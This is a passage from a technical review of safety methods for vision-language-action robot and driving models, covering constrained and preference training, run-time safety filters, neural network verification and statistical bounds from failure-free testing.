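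SafeDojo sets a limit of 0.2 on an unusual measure of risk, the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps of an imagined run. If every run included three steps of certain contact and no other risk, the measure would be 3/16, or about 0.19, and the policy would comply. The selected policy's predicted value averaged 0.101, so it reached strength 2 inside SafeDojo's world model. *SafeDojo* notes that this does not establish that the policy meets the constraint in actual use. Outside the imagined world, the paper's results support a claim of strength 1.

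### Learning from unsafe examples

Developers can also teach safety without setting a limit, by showing the model which behaviour to avoid. This requires records of unsafe runs. Ordinary robot benchmarks miss many of these runs because they record only whether the robot finished the task.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. The checks cover eight kinds of violation, such as pressing on something with more than 200 newtons of force, moving another object by more than 5 mm, or tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require it. On the tabletop benchmark, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. On the kitchen benchmark, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful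 runs included a violation.

Some of these violations are minor, and some may be unavoidable. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task may require the contact. But the results still show that a high success rate is poor evidence of safety. Two of the tabletop policies were trained with reinforcement learning, and they were safe in 76.4% and 78.2% of episodes, no better than many policies trained only on demonstrations.

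These tests can support a claim of strength 3, but only with a high bound on the failure rate. The safest tabletop policy was unsafe in 144 of 800 episodes. If the episodes are independent, a 95% confidence interval puts the policy's unsafe rate below about 21% on these simulated tasks.

Fan and colleagues then used the safety checks to train a model called π0.5. They ran it for 1,600 episodes on one set of tabletop tasks and built 607 pairs of episodes with matching starting positions. Both episodes in a pair completed the task, but only one was safe. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. Task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

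This use of preference training was efficient, because it removed almost two-fifths of the unsafe episodes with only 607 pairs. A reward for task success alone could not have taught the difference between the two runs in each pair, since both would score the same. The result has strength 1. DPO set no limit on violations, and the same checks supplied both the training labels and the test.

In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model on unsafe examples. They searched 103,000 samples of NavSim training data for moments when the car would come within two seconds of a collision, and found about 35,000. For each of these, a program kept the car in its lane, tried different patterns of acceleration and braking, and selected the path with the best NavSim score. The model learned to turn the dangerous path into the safer one. It then trained with a form of GRPO that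 moves its plans towards the safer path and away from the dangerous one.

On DeepAccident, a benchmark of simulated accidents, the model's planned paths collided in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for the best rival. The NavSim results show what each stage contributed:

| Training | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 98.2 | 95.2 | 81.1 | 87.8 |
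| + unsafe examples | 98.8 | 98.4 | 80.4 | 88.3 |
| + standard GRPO | 98.4 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.5 |
| + full version of GRPO | 98.6 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 89.1 |

The model avoided collisions best before reinforcement learning. Standard GRPO made it slightly worse on both collision measures but improved its progress, and its overall score went up. Tian and colleagues' full version reversed most of the decline in collision avoidance. These differences are small, but a limit on collisions is meant to prevent this kind of trade-off. SafeAlign-VLA has no such limit, so its results are of strength 1.

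### Correcting only the states that need it

Retraining a whole model to fix its dangerous behaviour can damage behaviour that was already safe. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) avoid this by leaving the original driving policy unchanged and training a separate network to correct it.

Their method divides states according to what the original policy would do. In some states, the original policy would stay safe forever, so it keeps control. In others, called recoverable states, it would eventually crash, but a different series of actions could bring the car back to a state that the original policy can handle. The second network adjusts the planned path only in recoverable states and stops once the car has left them for a state where the original policy is safe.

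Guan and Li tested the method in 1,708 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. For comparison, they also retrained the entire policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same unsafe scenarios.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
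| Retrained with reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Corrected only in recoverable states | 117 | 13 | 140 |

Both methods repaired nearly half of the failures, but ordinary retraining created so many new ones that the car became unsafe in almost three times as many scenarios as before. Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure leaves out 13 new failures. The net reduction is 43%, which is still substantial. The new failures show why a developer should test a safety fix on scenarios that the model already handled well.

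In one scenario, another vehicle pulls out from the side as the car approaches a red light. The original policy brakes, and the two vehicles collide. The corrected policy speeds up in three short bursts and passes with 53 cm to spare. The other vehicle follows its recorded path, so the test doesn't show what would happen if its driver also reacted.

The mathematical version of the method has a guarantee of strength 4. If a disturbance leaves the car in a recoverable state, the corrected policy brings it back without a crash. The proof assumes that each action has exactly one possible result and that the program correctly identifies which states are recoverable. In real traffic, the same action can have different results, and Guan and Li use neural networks to estimate which states are recoverable, so the tested system reaches only strength 1.

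The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the second controller and the switching rule both depend on trained networks instead of verified components, so a wrong estimate can leave the original policy in control when it is about to cause a crash.

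## Can a run-time safety filter supply the missing guarantee?

A safety filter provides the run-time check that constrained training lacks, and engineers can add one to a VLA model without retraining it. But the filter's proof needs a description of the scene, such as the position and size of each obstacle, and the hardest part is producing that description from camera images.

### AEGIS puts a barrier around the gripper

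Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, a filter for robot arms based on a control barrier function. Before the arm moves, AEGIS builds a simple model of the scene:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as a red milk carton.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn its pixels into points in space.
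3. A program discards points outside the workspace and the 20% furthest from the centre, then keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

During the task, the filter runs 20 times a second. If h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, the barrier condition is dh/dt ≥ −10h. The gripper may approach at up to 50 cm/s when the gap is 5 cm, and at up to 10 cm/s when it is 1 cm. The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds.

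Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and each ellipsoid fully encloses what it represents. This is a claim of strength 4, but the clean-up in step 3 can break its assumptions. Discarding the furthest fifth of the points removes stray measurements but could also cut off the handle of a pan.

To test AEGIS, the researchers built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in an existing simulated benchmark. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The researchers applied the filter to the VLA model π0.5 and also tested another model, OpenVLA-OFT, without a filter.

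| Policy | No collision (gripper can't rotate) | Task completed (gripper can't rotate) | No collision (full motion) | Task completed (full motion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

(The paper prints 5.7% where the table has 11.3%, but its scores for the four groups of tasks average 11.3%.)

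AEGIS made collision-free episodes about four times as common. The robot also completed more tasks overall, partly because it knocked over fewer obstacles, which can block the target when they fall. On the long tasks, however, completion with full motion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

Even so, 31% of episodes with full motion included a collision, although the theorem rules out collisions between the gripper and the obstacle. Hu and colleagues blame the perception steps, which sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or removed too many of its points. The rest of the arm also had no protection.

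### How much would better perception and coverage help?

Agarwal (2026) reran AEGIS in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* and found collisions in 30.8% of episodes, almost the same rate. Agarwal's own filter extends the method to five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks the hazard as it moves.

In one test, the hazard moved 30 cm and stopped. The filter's collision rate was 22.4% when it relied on cameras and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. Perfect perception would have prevented less than a fifth of the remaining collisions. The filter only approximates how the arm's links move, and it leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. The benchmark also counts any disturbance of the hazard by more than 1 mm as a collision, even if the robot never touched it.

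*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. Its filter maps all occupied space around the robot, so nobody has to name an obstacle. It then computes a smooth barrier function that is zero on every mapped surface and positive in free space. In the paper's version of SafeLIBERO, which counts collisions differently, the robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS and 23.1% without a filter. Leaving the held object unprotected reduced the figure to 76.7%.

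The result supports a claim of strength 3, with a collision rate below about 10% in this simulator. But the robot completed its task without a collision in only 52.1% of episodes, about the same as with AEGIS (54.4%).

### Using the policy's own attention

AEGIS identifies the obstacle only once, because its vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a faster source of information inside the policy. A transformer policy such as π0.5 contains many attention heads, which determine how strongly each part of the input affects the result. One of these heads focused mainly on the object the arm was moving towards.

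The KNOWS filter tracks every movable object in the scene and measures how much attention each one receives relative to its size. If one object has a clear lead, the filter treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, collisions occurred in 27% of these episodes with KNOWS, 71% with a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start, and 76% without a filter. When obstacles stayed still, the fixed-position filter did better than KNOWS, with collisions in 21% of episodes rather than 27%, though it had the advantage of information from the simulator.

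KNOWS, however, depends on the policy it is supposed to guard. If the policy reaches for a wine glass instead of the cup next to it, its attention may mark the glass as the target, and the filter then stops protecting the glass. The paper's data suggest that the signal tends to be least reliable when the policy is about to fail. When a successful episode was paired at random with a failed one, the successful one had more early attention on the correct object 89% of the time. Park and colleagues also describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

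### Learning to prevent a spill

A robot gripper can avoid every obstacle and still spill the contents of a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for such failures, using an open bag of Skittles sweets as an example.

The filter uses a world model that turns camera images into a compact internal state, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. People labelled images in which sweets had spilled, and a classifier learned to recognise a spill from the latent state. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then trained a fallback policy that tries to prevent spills and estimated the reachability value, which is negative if a spill is unavoidable. At run time, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and switches to the fallback if that state's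 value is too low.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the exact safe set. Starting from 250 states where the car could avoid the obstacle, the image-based fallback avoided it in 240 cases. A similar learned fallback that received the car's exact position avoided it in 246.

The policy used on the real arm had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15, and three of those four lost less than 5% of the sweets.

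These results have strength 1. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained a world model on data without right turns, the filter wrongly treated states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. This error is cautious, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can also hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, causing the filter to miss a failure.

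A filter trained to prevent spills also gives no protection against a different harm, such as putting the bag on a hot stove. *AnySafe* (2025) reduces this problem by letting a user supply an image of a new situation to avoid, but the user still has to think of that situation.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Most guardrails for language models flag a dangerous output and block it, but blocking does not help a car that is already heading for an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) puts into practice the approach that Bajcsy and Fisac, two of its authors, had proposed in theory.

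The guardrail ReGuard is a language model with one billion parameters. It receives a written description of a simulated car's position, the obstacles and the edges of the road. For each possible action (steering left, steering right or going straight), it estimates Q, the smallest safety margin the car would have if it took that action and then steered as safely as possible. The monitor accepts a proposed action if its Q is positive. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes the action with the highest Q.

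ReGuard is trained on what happens to the simulated car over many steps, not on labels for whether text looks dangerous. When ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the car's exact state succeeded in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model tested, succeeded in 39.5%.

Pandya and colleagues then applied ReGuard to three other language models. For comparison, they trained a flag-and-block guardrail, modelled on LlamaGuard, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. The flag-and-block guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. Models using it succeeded no more often than unguarded models.

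Adding a separate recovery policy to the flag-and-block guardrail hardly helped, because the monitor's alarm often came too late for recovery. ReGuard learns detection and recovery together, and it had the highest success rate with all three models.

ReGuard's monitor still predicts recovery too often. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail. This matters because the proof for safety filters assumes that the monitor correctly predicts whether the recovery policy will work.

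### The guarantee covers only the estimated scene

Suppose a filter keeps the gripper at least 5 cm from an obstacle's estimated surface. If the real surface is 8 cm closer to the gripper than estimated, the gripper can push 3 cm into the obstacle while the filter still calculates a safe gap. The filter's safety proof is correct for the estimated scene, and the filter would log no violation.

A wider margin can solve this if engineers know how large the error can be. To keep a real clearance of 5 cm despite an 8 cm error, the filter needs a margin of 13 cm. A gripper 12 cm wide would then need a 38 cm gap between two objects, instead of 22 cm. On a crowded table, the gripper may be unable to reach anything.

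Agarwal measured the effect of such errors in simulation. Shifting the estimated ellipsoid by 2.5 cm removed 8% of the filter's reduction in collisions, and a 5 cm shift removed 27%. The median error in locating the hazard's centre was 2.1 cm, so the method tolerates typical errors fairly well. But in 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named the wrong object, and the filter protected that object instead. These failures did not show up in the overall collision rate, which was the same as with correct names.

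Moving hazards cause a further problem, because the AEGIS condition treats the obstacle as stationary. Suppose a hazard approaches at speed w and the filter always measures the gap perfectly. When the gap reaches zero, the filter stops the gripper from approaching but doesn't make it retreat. Once the ellipsoids overlap, it must retreat at ten times the depth of the overlap per second. If the policy does not retreat any faster by itself, the overlap grows until the two speeds match:

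overlap = w / 10

In 0.1 seconds, a hazard moving at 5 cm/s, the speed in Agarwal's tests, travels 5 mm, while a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm.

Wilkinson and colleagues include the obstacle's motion in their barrier condition. In a demonstration on a real arm, the barrier value stayed positive while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. But the system updates its barrier function 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that avoiding a fast object may require the arm to move faster than it can.

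### How much time does the filter have?

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Or (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. It reacts after 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and needs a margin of 0.2 metres:

distance needed = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m

If the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, the filter should block the movement. With no delay, the robot would need only 0.65 metres and could go ahead.

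The barrier calculation is fast, but interpreting the scene can be slow. KNOWS uses 49 of the 50 milliseconds available at each step. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned network to check each chunk of actions. Each check takes 184 milliseconds on average, during which the warehouse robot would travel 22 cm. The network also approved 2% of the invalid chunks in its test, so it reduces risk but doesn't provide a guarantee.

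### When the filter and the policy conflict

In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the robot avoided the hazard but failed its task in 1.5% of episodes without filtering and 21.9% with it. Many of these episodes might otherwise have ended in a collision. In one group of tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the completion rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some tasks failed because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

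Filtering can also cause distribution shift. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm to heights rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and could not return to its task. The problem is harder when the policy outputs actions in chunks, because it chose the later commands before the filter changed the earlier ones. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore adjusts a whole chunk at once. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the chunk as a path that the arm can rejoin after a detour.

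Sometimes no available action satisfies the barrier condition. KNOWS then stops the arm, while Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action and so offers no protection. Neither response is a verified fallback like the one in a Simplex system.

### Harms that have no shape

A robot can place a power bank on a hot stove without bumping into anything. A filter that only prevents collisions would not intervene, because the stove is the intended destination.

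*RoboSafe* (2025) has a vision-language model write short logical rules that a program can run to check whether an action is dangerous. For example, a rule can allow a robot to turn on a microwave unless there is a metal fork inside. Other rules cover sequences of actions, such as requiring the robot to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. The paper reports 36.8% fewer risky actions than with leading alternatives, but the rules depend on the vision-language model recognising the danger.

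Combining these checks is harder than building any one of them. The head of the company STATE16, Or, reviewed eleven areas of research and concluded that none provides a complete check between a learned model and the machine it controls. Barrier functions depend on a reliable estimate of the scene. Text guardrails check whether a request is harmful but not whether the movement is physically safe. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can raise an alarm but don't choose a fallback.

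The review's main concern is silent failure, in which a robot keeps operating normally while acting on incorrect information about the world. It finds no agreed way to decide when an estimate is reliable enough for a particular action, and no common format for recording why a system allowed the action. It also proposes separate measures for how many unsafe actions a filter stops, how many it stops in time and how many safe actions it blocks. A collision rate alone does not show whether a filter missed a danger or reacted too late.

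### Why use an imperfect filter?

A filter is much easier to examine than a VLA model. The optimisation in AEGIS has a single constraint, so an engineer can supply obstacles of known size and check every correction without running the policy. The engineer can also test the perception system separately by comparing its estimates with measured objects. If the arm hits something, the engineer can use the records to check whether the perception system misplaced the object or the filter failed to find a safe action.

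Developers can also keep the filter when they change the policy. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter for a human operator and two learned policies, and it did not interfere with the policy that already handled the bag well. ReGuard worked with three language models without retraining. When Agarwal simplified π0.5's calculations to make it faster, the filtered robot's collision rate rose only slightly, from 22.4% to 22.9%, but the share of tasks it completed safely fell by 3.5 percentage points.

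Filters have also reduced contact with hazards on real robots. Agarwal's arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. If the trials were independent, 3 in 16 is consistent with a true contact rate of up to about 42%, at 95% confidence. A developer who wants a much lower bound has to test the complete robot many more times. They also have to repeat at least some of those tests after changing the policy, because the new policy may move the arm into places where the perception system is less accurate.

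## Can a trained policy be verified before it is deployed?

Verification would establish how a policy behaves across a range of situations before it is deployed, whereas a filter checks the policy's actions while the robot is working. Engineers can try to prove how the policy will behave from the network's weights, estimate it from many trials, or combine simulation with statistical bounds.

Some work on VLA models uses "verification" more loosely. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026), the "verifier" is another trained network. The system rewords the instruction in several ways, samples action chunks for each wording, and uses the network's scores to choose one. Pre-VLA, the run-time check described earlier, also relies on a learned score, which Sun and colleagues found to be correct for 95.4% of action chunks. Such scores can improve a policy's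 behaviour (strength 1), but they do not prove anything about how it will behave.

### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

A formal verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a rule about the outputs. It either proves that the outputs satisfy the rule for every input in the set, finds an input for which they don't (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

Here is a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. They are of the common ReLU type, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

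y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method works out the range of each neuron separately. Each outputs between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that y is at most 2, and the proof fails. In fact, one neuron is always off, so y never exceeds 1. The method can't show this because it doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of x by placing a straight line above each neuron's output:

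ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1, which proves the rule.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose, so the verifier splits the input set and checks each part. In the example, splitting at zero leaves only one active neuron in each half, and even the simple method then gives y ≤ 1. But in the worst case, every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons would produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers can often avoid most of this work because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small input set.

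### From ACAS Xu to networks with 138 million parameters

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. In 2017, the developers of Reluplex, an early verifier, tested it on these networks, using ten rules about the advice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, a tool called PyRAT proved each of the first 45 ACAS Xu cases in under three seconds.

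The competition's main track had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and settled 94% of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules about it. The same network was also the largest a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

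A VLA model with seven billion parameters is about 50 times larger than that classifier, and ScaleVLA's backbone is 4,000 times larger. VLA models are also transformers, which are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses networks that its designers deliberately kept small, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. In each case, the verifier tries to prove that the network gives a tiny picture the same label if each colour value changes by at most one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases, while a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200.

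Verifiers can have bugs too. The transformer benchmark excludes cases with known counterexamples, so it may not expose a tool that reports false proofs. Across the main track, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They eventually want tools to output proofs that other software can check.

Counterexamples can be as useful as proofs. One benchmark tests three networks that recognise road signs, two of which correctly identify over 95% of German signs. In 36 of 45 cases, the verification tool α,β-CROWN found a small change to the image that changed the network's answer. No tool proved the network robust to such changes in any of the other nine cases.

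Developers can train a network to resist small changes to its input, but it usually becomes less accurate. In one benchmark, a network trained to withstand changes of two levels out of 255 labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly, while the same design trained for eight levels labelled 57.2% correctly. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) derives a theoretical limit on how capable and robust a VLA model can be at once, but current models are so far below it that it doesn't predict how much capability a model would lose by being made robust.

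### What changes in a feedback loop

These proofs cover a single pass through a network. For a robot, the verifier has to start with a set of possible states, find every action the network could output, use the physics to find every possible next state, and repeat. This calculation finds the states that one fixed controller could reach, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability looks for the best possible controller.

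Small overestimates can build up quickly. Suppose a controller halves a robot's offset from its course at every step:

next offset = x − 0.5x

If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But a verifier that treats the correction as independent of x must allow for the worst combination, where x is 1 and a correction of 0.5 pushes it further from zero. The verifier's range for x therefore grows by half at each step and reaches ±58 after ten. Good tools track how the correction depends on x, but for a neural network they can usually do so only approximately.

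Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 feedback problems. The table shows some results for one of them, CORA:

| Task | Hidden layers in controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | Five layers of 20 neurons (as described) | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | Three of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
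| Steer round an obstacle, ordinary training | Two of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Steer round an obstacle, robust training | Two of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | Two of 256 | 40 s | Undecided after 95 s |

In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the possible states grew out of control. In the obstacle task, training the robust controller on sets of possible states instead of single states let CORA verify it about 180 times faster.

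The competition also includes a version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. CORA proved three of the eight cases safe and found violations in the other five. In the two cases with the fastest initial descent, the violation doesn't show that the network gave bad advice, because even the strongest climb the model allows would have come too late to keep the required 100 feet of vertical separation.

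The docking controller has roughly 68,000 parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a seven-billion-parameter VLA model. These controllers also receive positions and speeds instead of images, and the proofs cover a narrow range of starting conditions. In the braking task, each car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Faster computers would help verify larger networks and longer drives, but they would not help with stating the rule to be verified. For an aircraft system, "the other aircraft is less than a kilometre away" is a condition on one input number. A driving model receives the brightness of every pixel, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. The values change with clothing, posture, distance and light, and a poster of a person can produce almost the same values as a real person.

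Verifiers usually avoid this problem by starting with one picture and considering all pictures close to it. They can then prove that if the network detects a pedestrian in the original picture, it will still detect one after any small change to the pixels. A person still has to decide whether the original picture shows a pedestrian, and the proof doesn't cover pictures of other pedestrians.

Even ordinary camera movement is hard to describe this way. The MetaRoom benchmark calculates how much each pixel could change when an indoor robot's camera moves or turns slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot arm moving at 5 cm/s covers in a fifth of a millisecond.

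Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces an image of what a car's camera would see. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats both as one large network and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input in a given range. This range is defined over five meaningful numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

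This makes the rule possible to write, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proof doesn't cover that case. A trained pedestrian detector could also serve as the definition of a pedestrian, but then the rule would not apply to any person the detector misses. In both cases, the developer needs separate evidence that the learned model represents the real world well enough.

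### What has anyone proved about a VLA model?

The closest results from 2025 and 2026 prove narrower claims than "this robot will not hurt anyone". *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends against an attacker who sticks a patch on an object to mislead a robot. The system covers parts of the camera image with masks, chosen so that any patch up to a certain size is hidden by at least one of them. It accepts an action predicted with one mask only if adding each possible second mask barely changes the action. One of those second masks must hide the patch, so the accepted action is close to a prediction that the attacker could not influence.

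The proof applies to whole runs and to attackers who adapt, provided the patch stays within the size limit. But it guarantees only that the model behaves consistently with and without a patch, not that its behavior is safe. A model that would put a power bank on a hot stove without a patch can do the same with one and still satisfy the certificate.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend a method that runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The answers must fall into distinct classes, such as commands to a service robot. In the usual version, if a share p of the noisy copies gives the same answer, no change to the input smaller than

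radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With σ at 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.58. Turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of size 1.73, so this certificate would not cover it. Since p comes from a sample, the certificate also holds only with a stated confidence.

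Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, estimate which actions a robot policy that uses camera images could produce when the camera moves slightly. The image encoder is too large to include in this calculation, so they leave it unchanged and measure how its output varies across a sample of small camera movements. They then calculate which actions the rest of the policy could produce from that range of outputs, and train the policy to narrow the range of actions. Because the encoder's range comes from samples, the result is a statistical bound instead of a proof.

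### How many failure-free trials are enough?

Testing avoids the problem of size, because the tester only needs to run the policy and count failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

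For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. The earlier bounds for tests with no failures follow from this rule. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, a developer needs about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

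The test is also hard to pass. A car as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The chance would rise to 22% for a car with half the human death rate and 74% for a car with a tenth of it. After one death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Less severe events are much easier to measure, because they are more common:

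| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20%, if similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A developer could therefore collect useful evidence about crashes before launch, but probably not about deaths. Companies such as Waymo gather most of that evidence while already carrying passengers.

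### Do earlier miles count after fine-tuning?

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same policy, so strictly the trial count returns to zero after fine-tuning. This matters in practice because ordinary retraining in Guan and Li's simulations caused far more failures than it repaired.

Earlier miles could still count if the developer showed that the new policy rarely acts differently. Imagine the old and new policies making the same trip. Until their first different action, they see exactly the same things, so

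new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + (share of trips with a difference × new policy's failure rate on those trips)

The developer can estimate that share by running the new policy on recordings of the old one, because each recording remains accurate until the new policy chooses a different action.

Suppose the policies differ on 1% of trips, and all trips are equally long. To keep the added risk below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the death rate on those trips must be below 1.09 per million miles. Showing this takes 2.75 million miles of such trips instead of 275 million ordinary miles. But the developer saves time only by recreating those trips, because encountering enough of them on ordinary roads would still take 275 million miles of driving.

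This argument suits a policy that chooses from a fixed list, such as DriveDPO's 8,192 paths. If a policy outputs a steering angle instead, fine-tuning will probably change almost every command slightly, so nearly every trip counts as different. The developer would also have to show that these small differences die out, which can't be assumed given Simchowitz and colleagues' results on continuous actions.

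A less strict method counts each mile driven before an update as a fraction of a mile driven after it. If the fraction is one tenth, 275 million old miles count as 27.5 million new ones. The developer could base the fraction on how much failure rates changed after previous updates, but a few harmless updates are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

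Kalra and Paddock suggest accelerated testing and simulation as additions to road testing. One way to accelerate a simulation is importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations common and then corrects for having done so:

failure rate = average of ( failure × real frequency / simulated frequency )

"Failure" is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a driver cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles. A developer simulates 1,000 of these events, and the car crashes in 100 of them. The estimated rate of such crashes is 0.1 × 1/100,000 per mile, or one per million miles. Estimating that rate as precisely from ordinary driving would take about 110 million miles.

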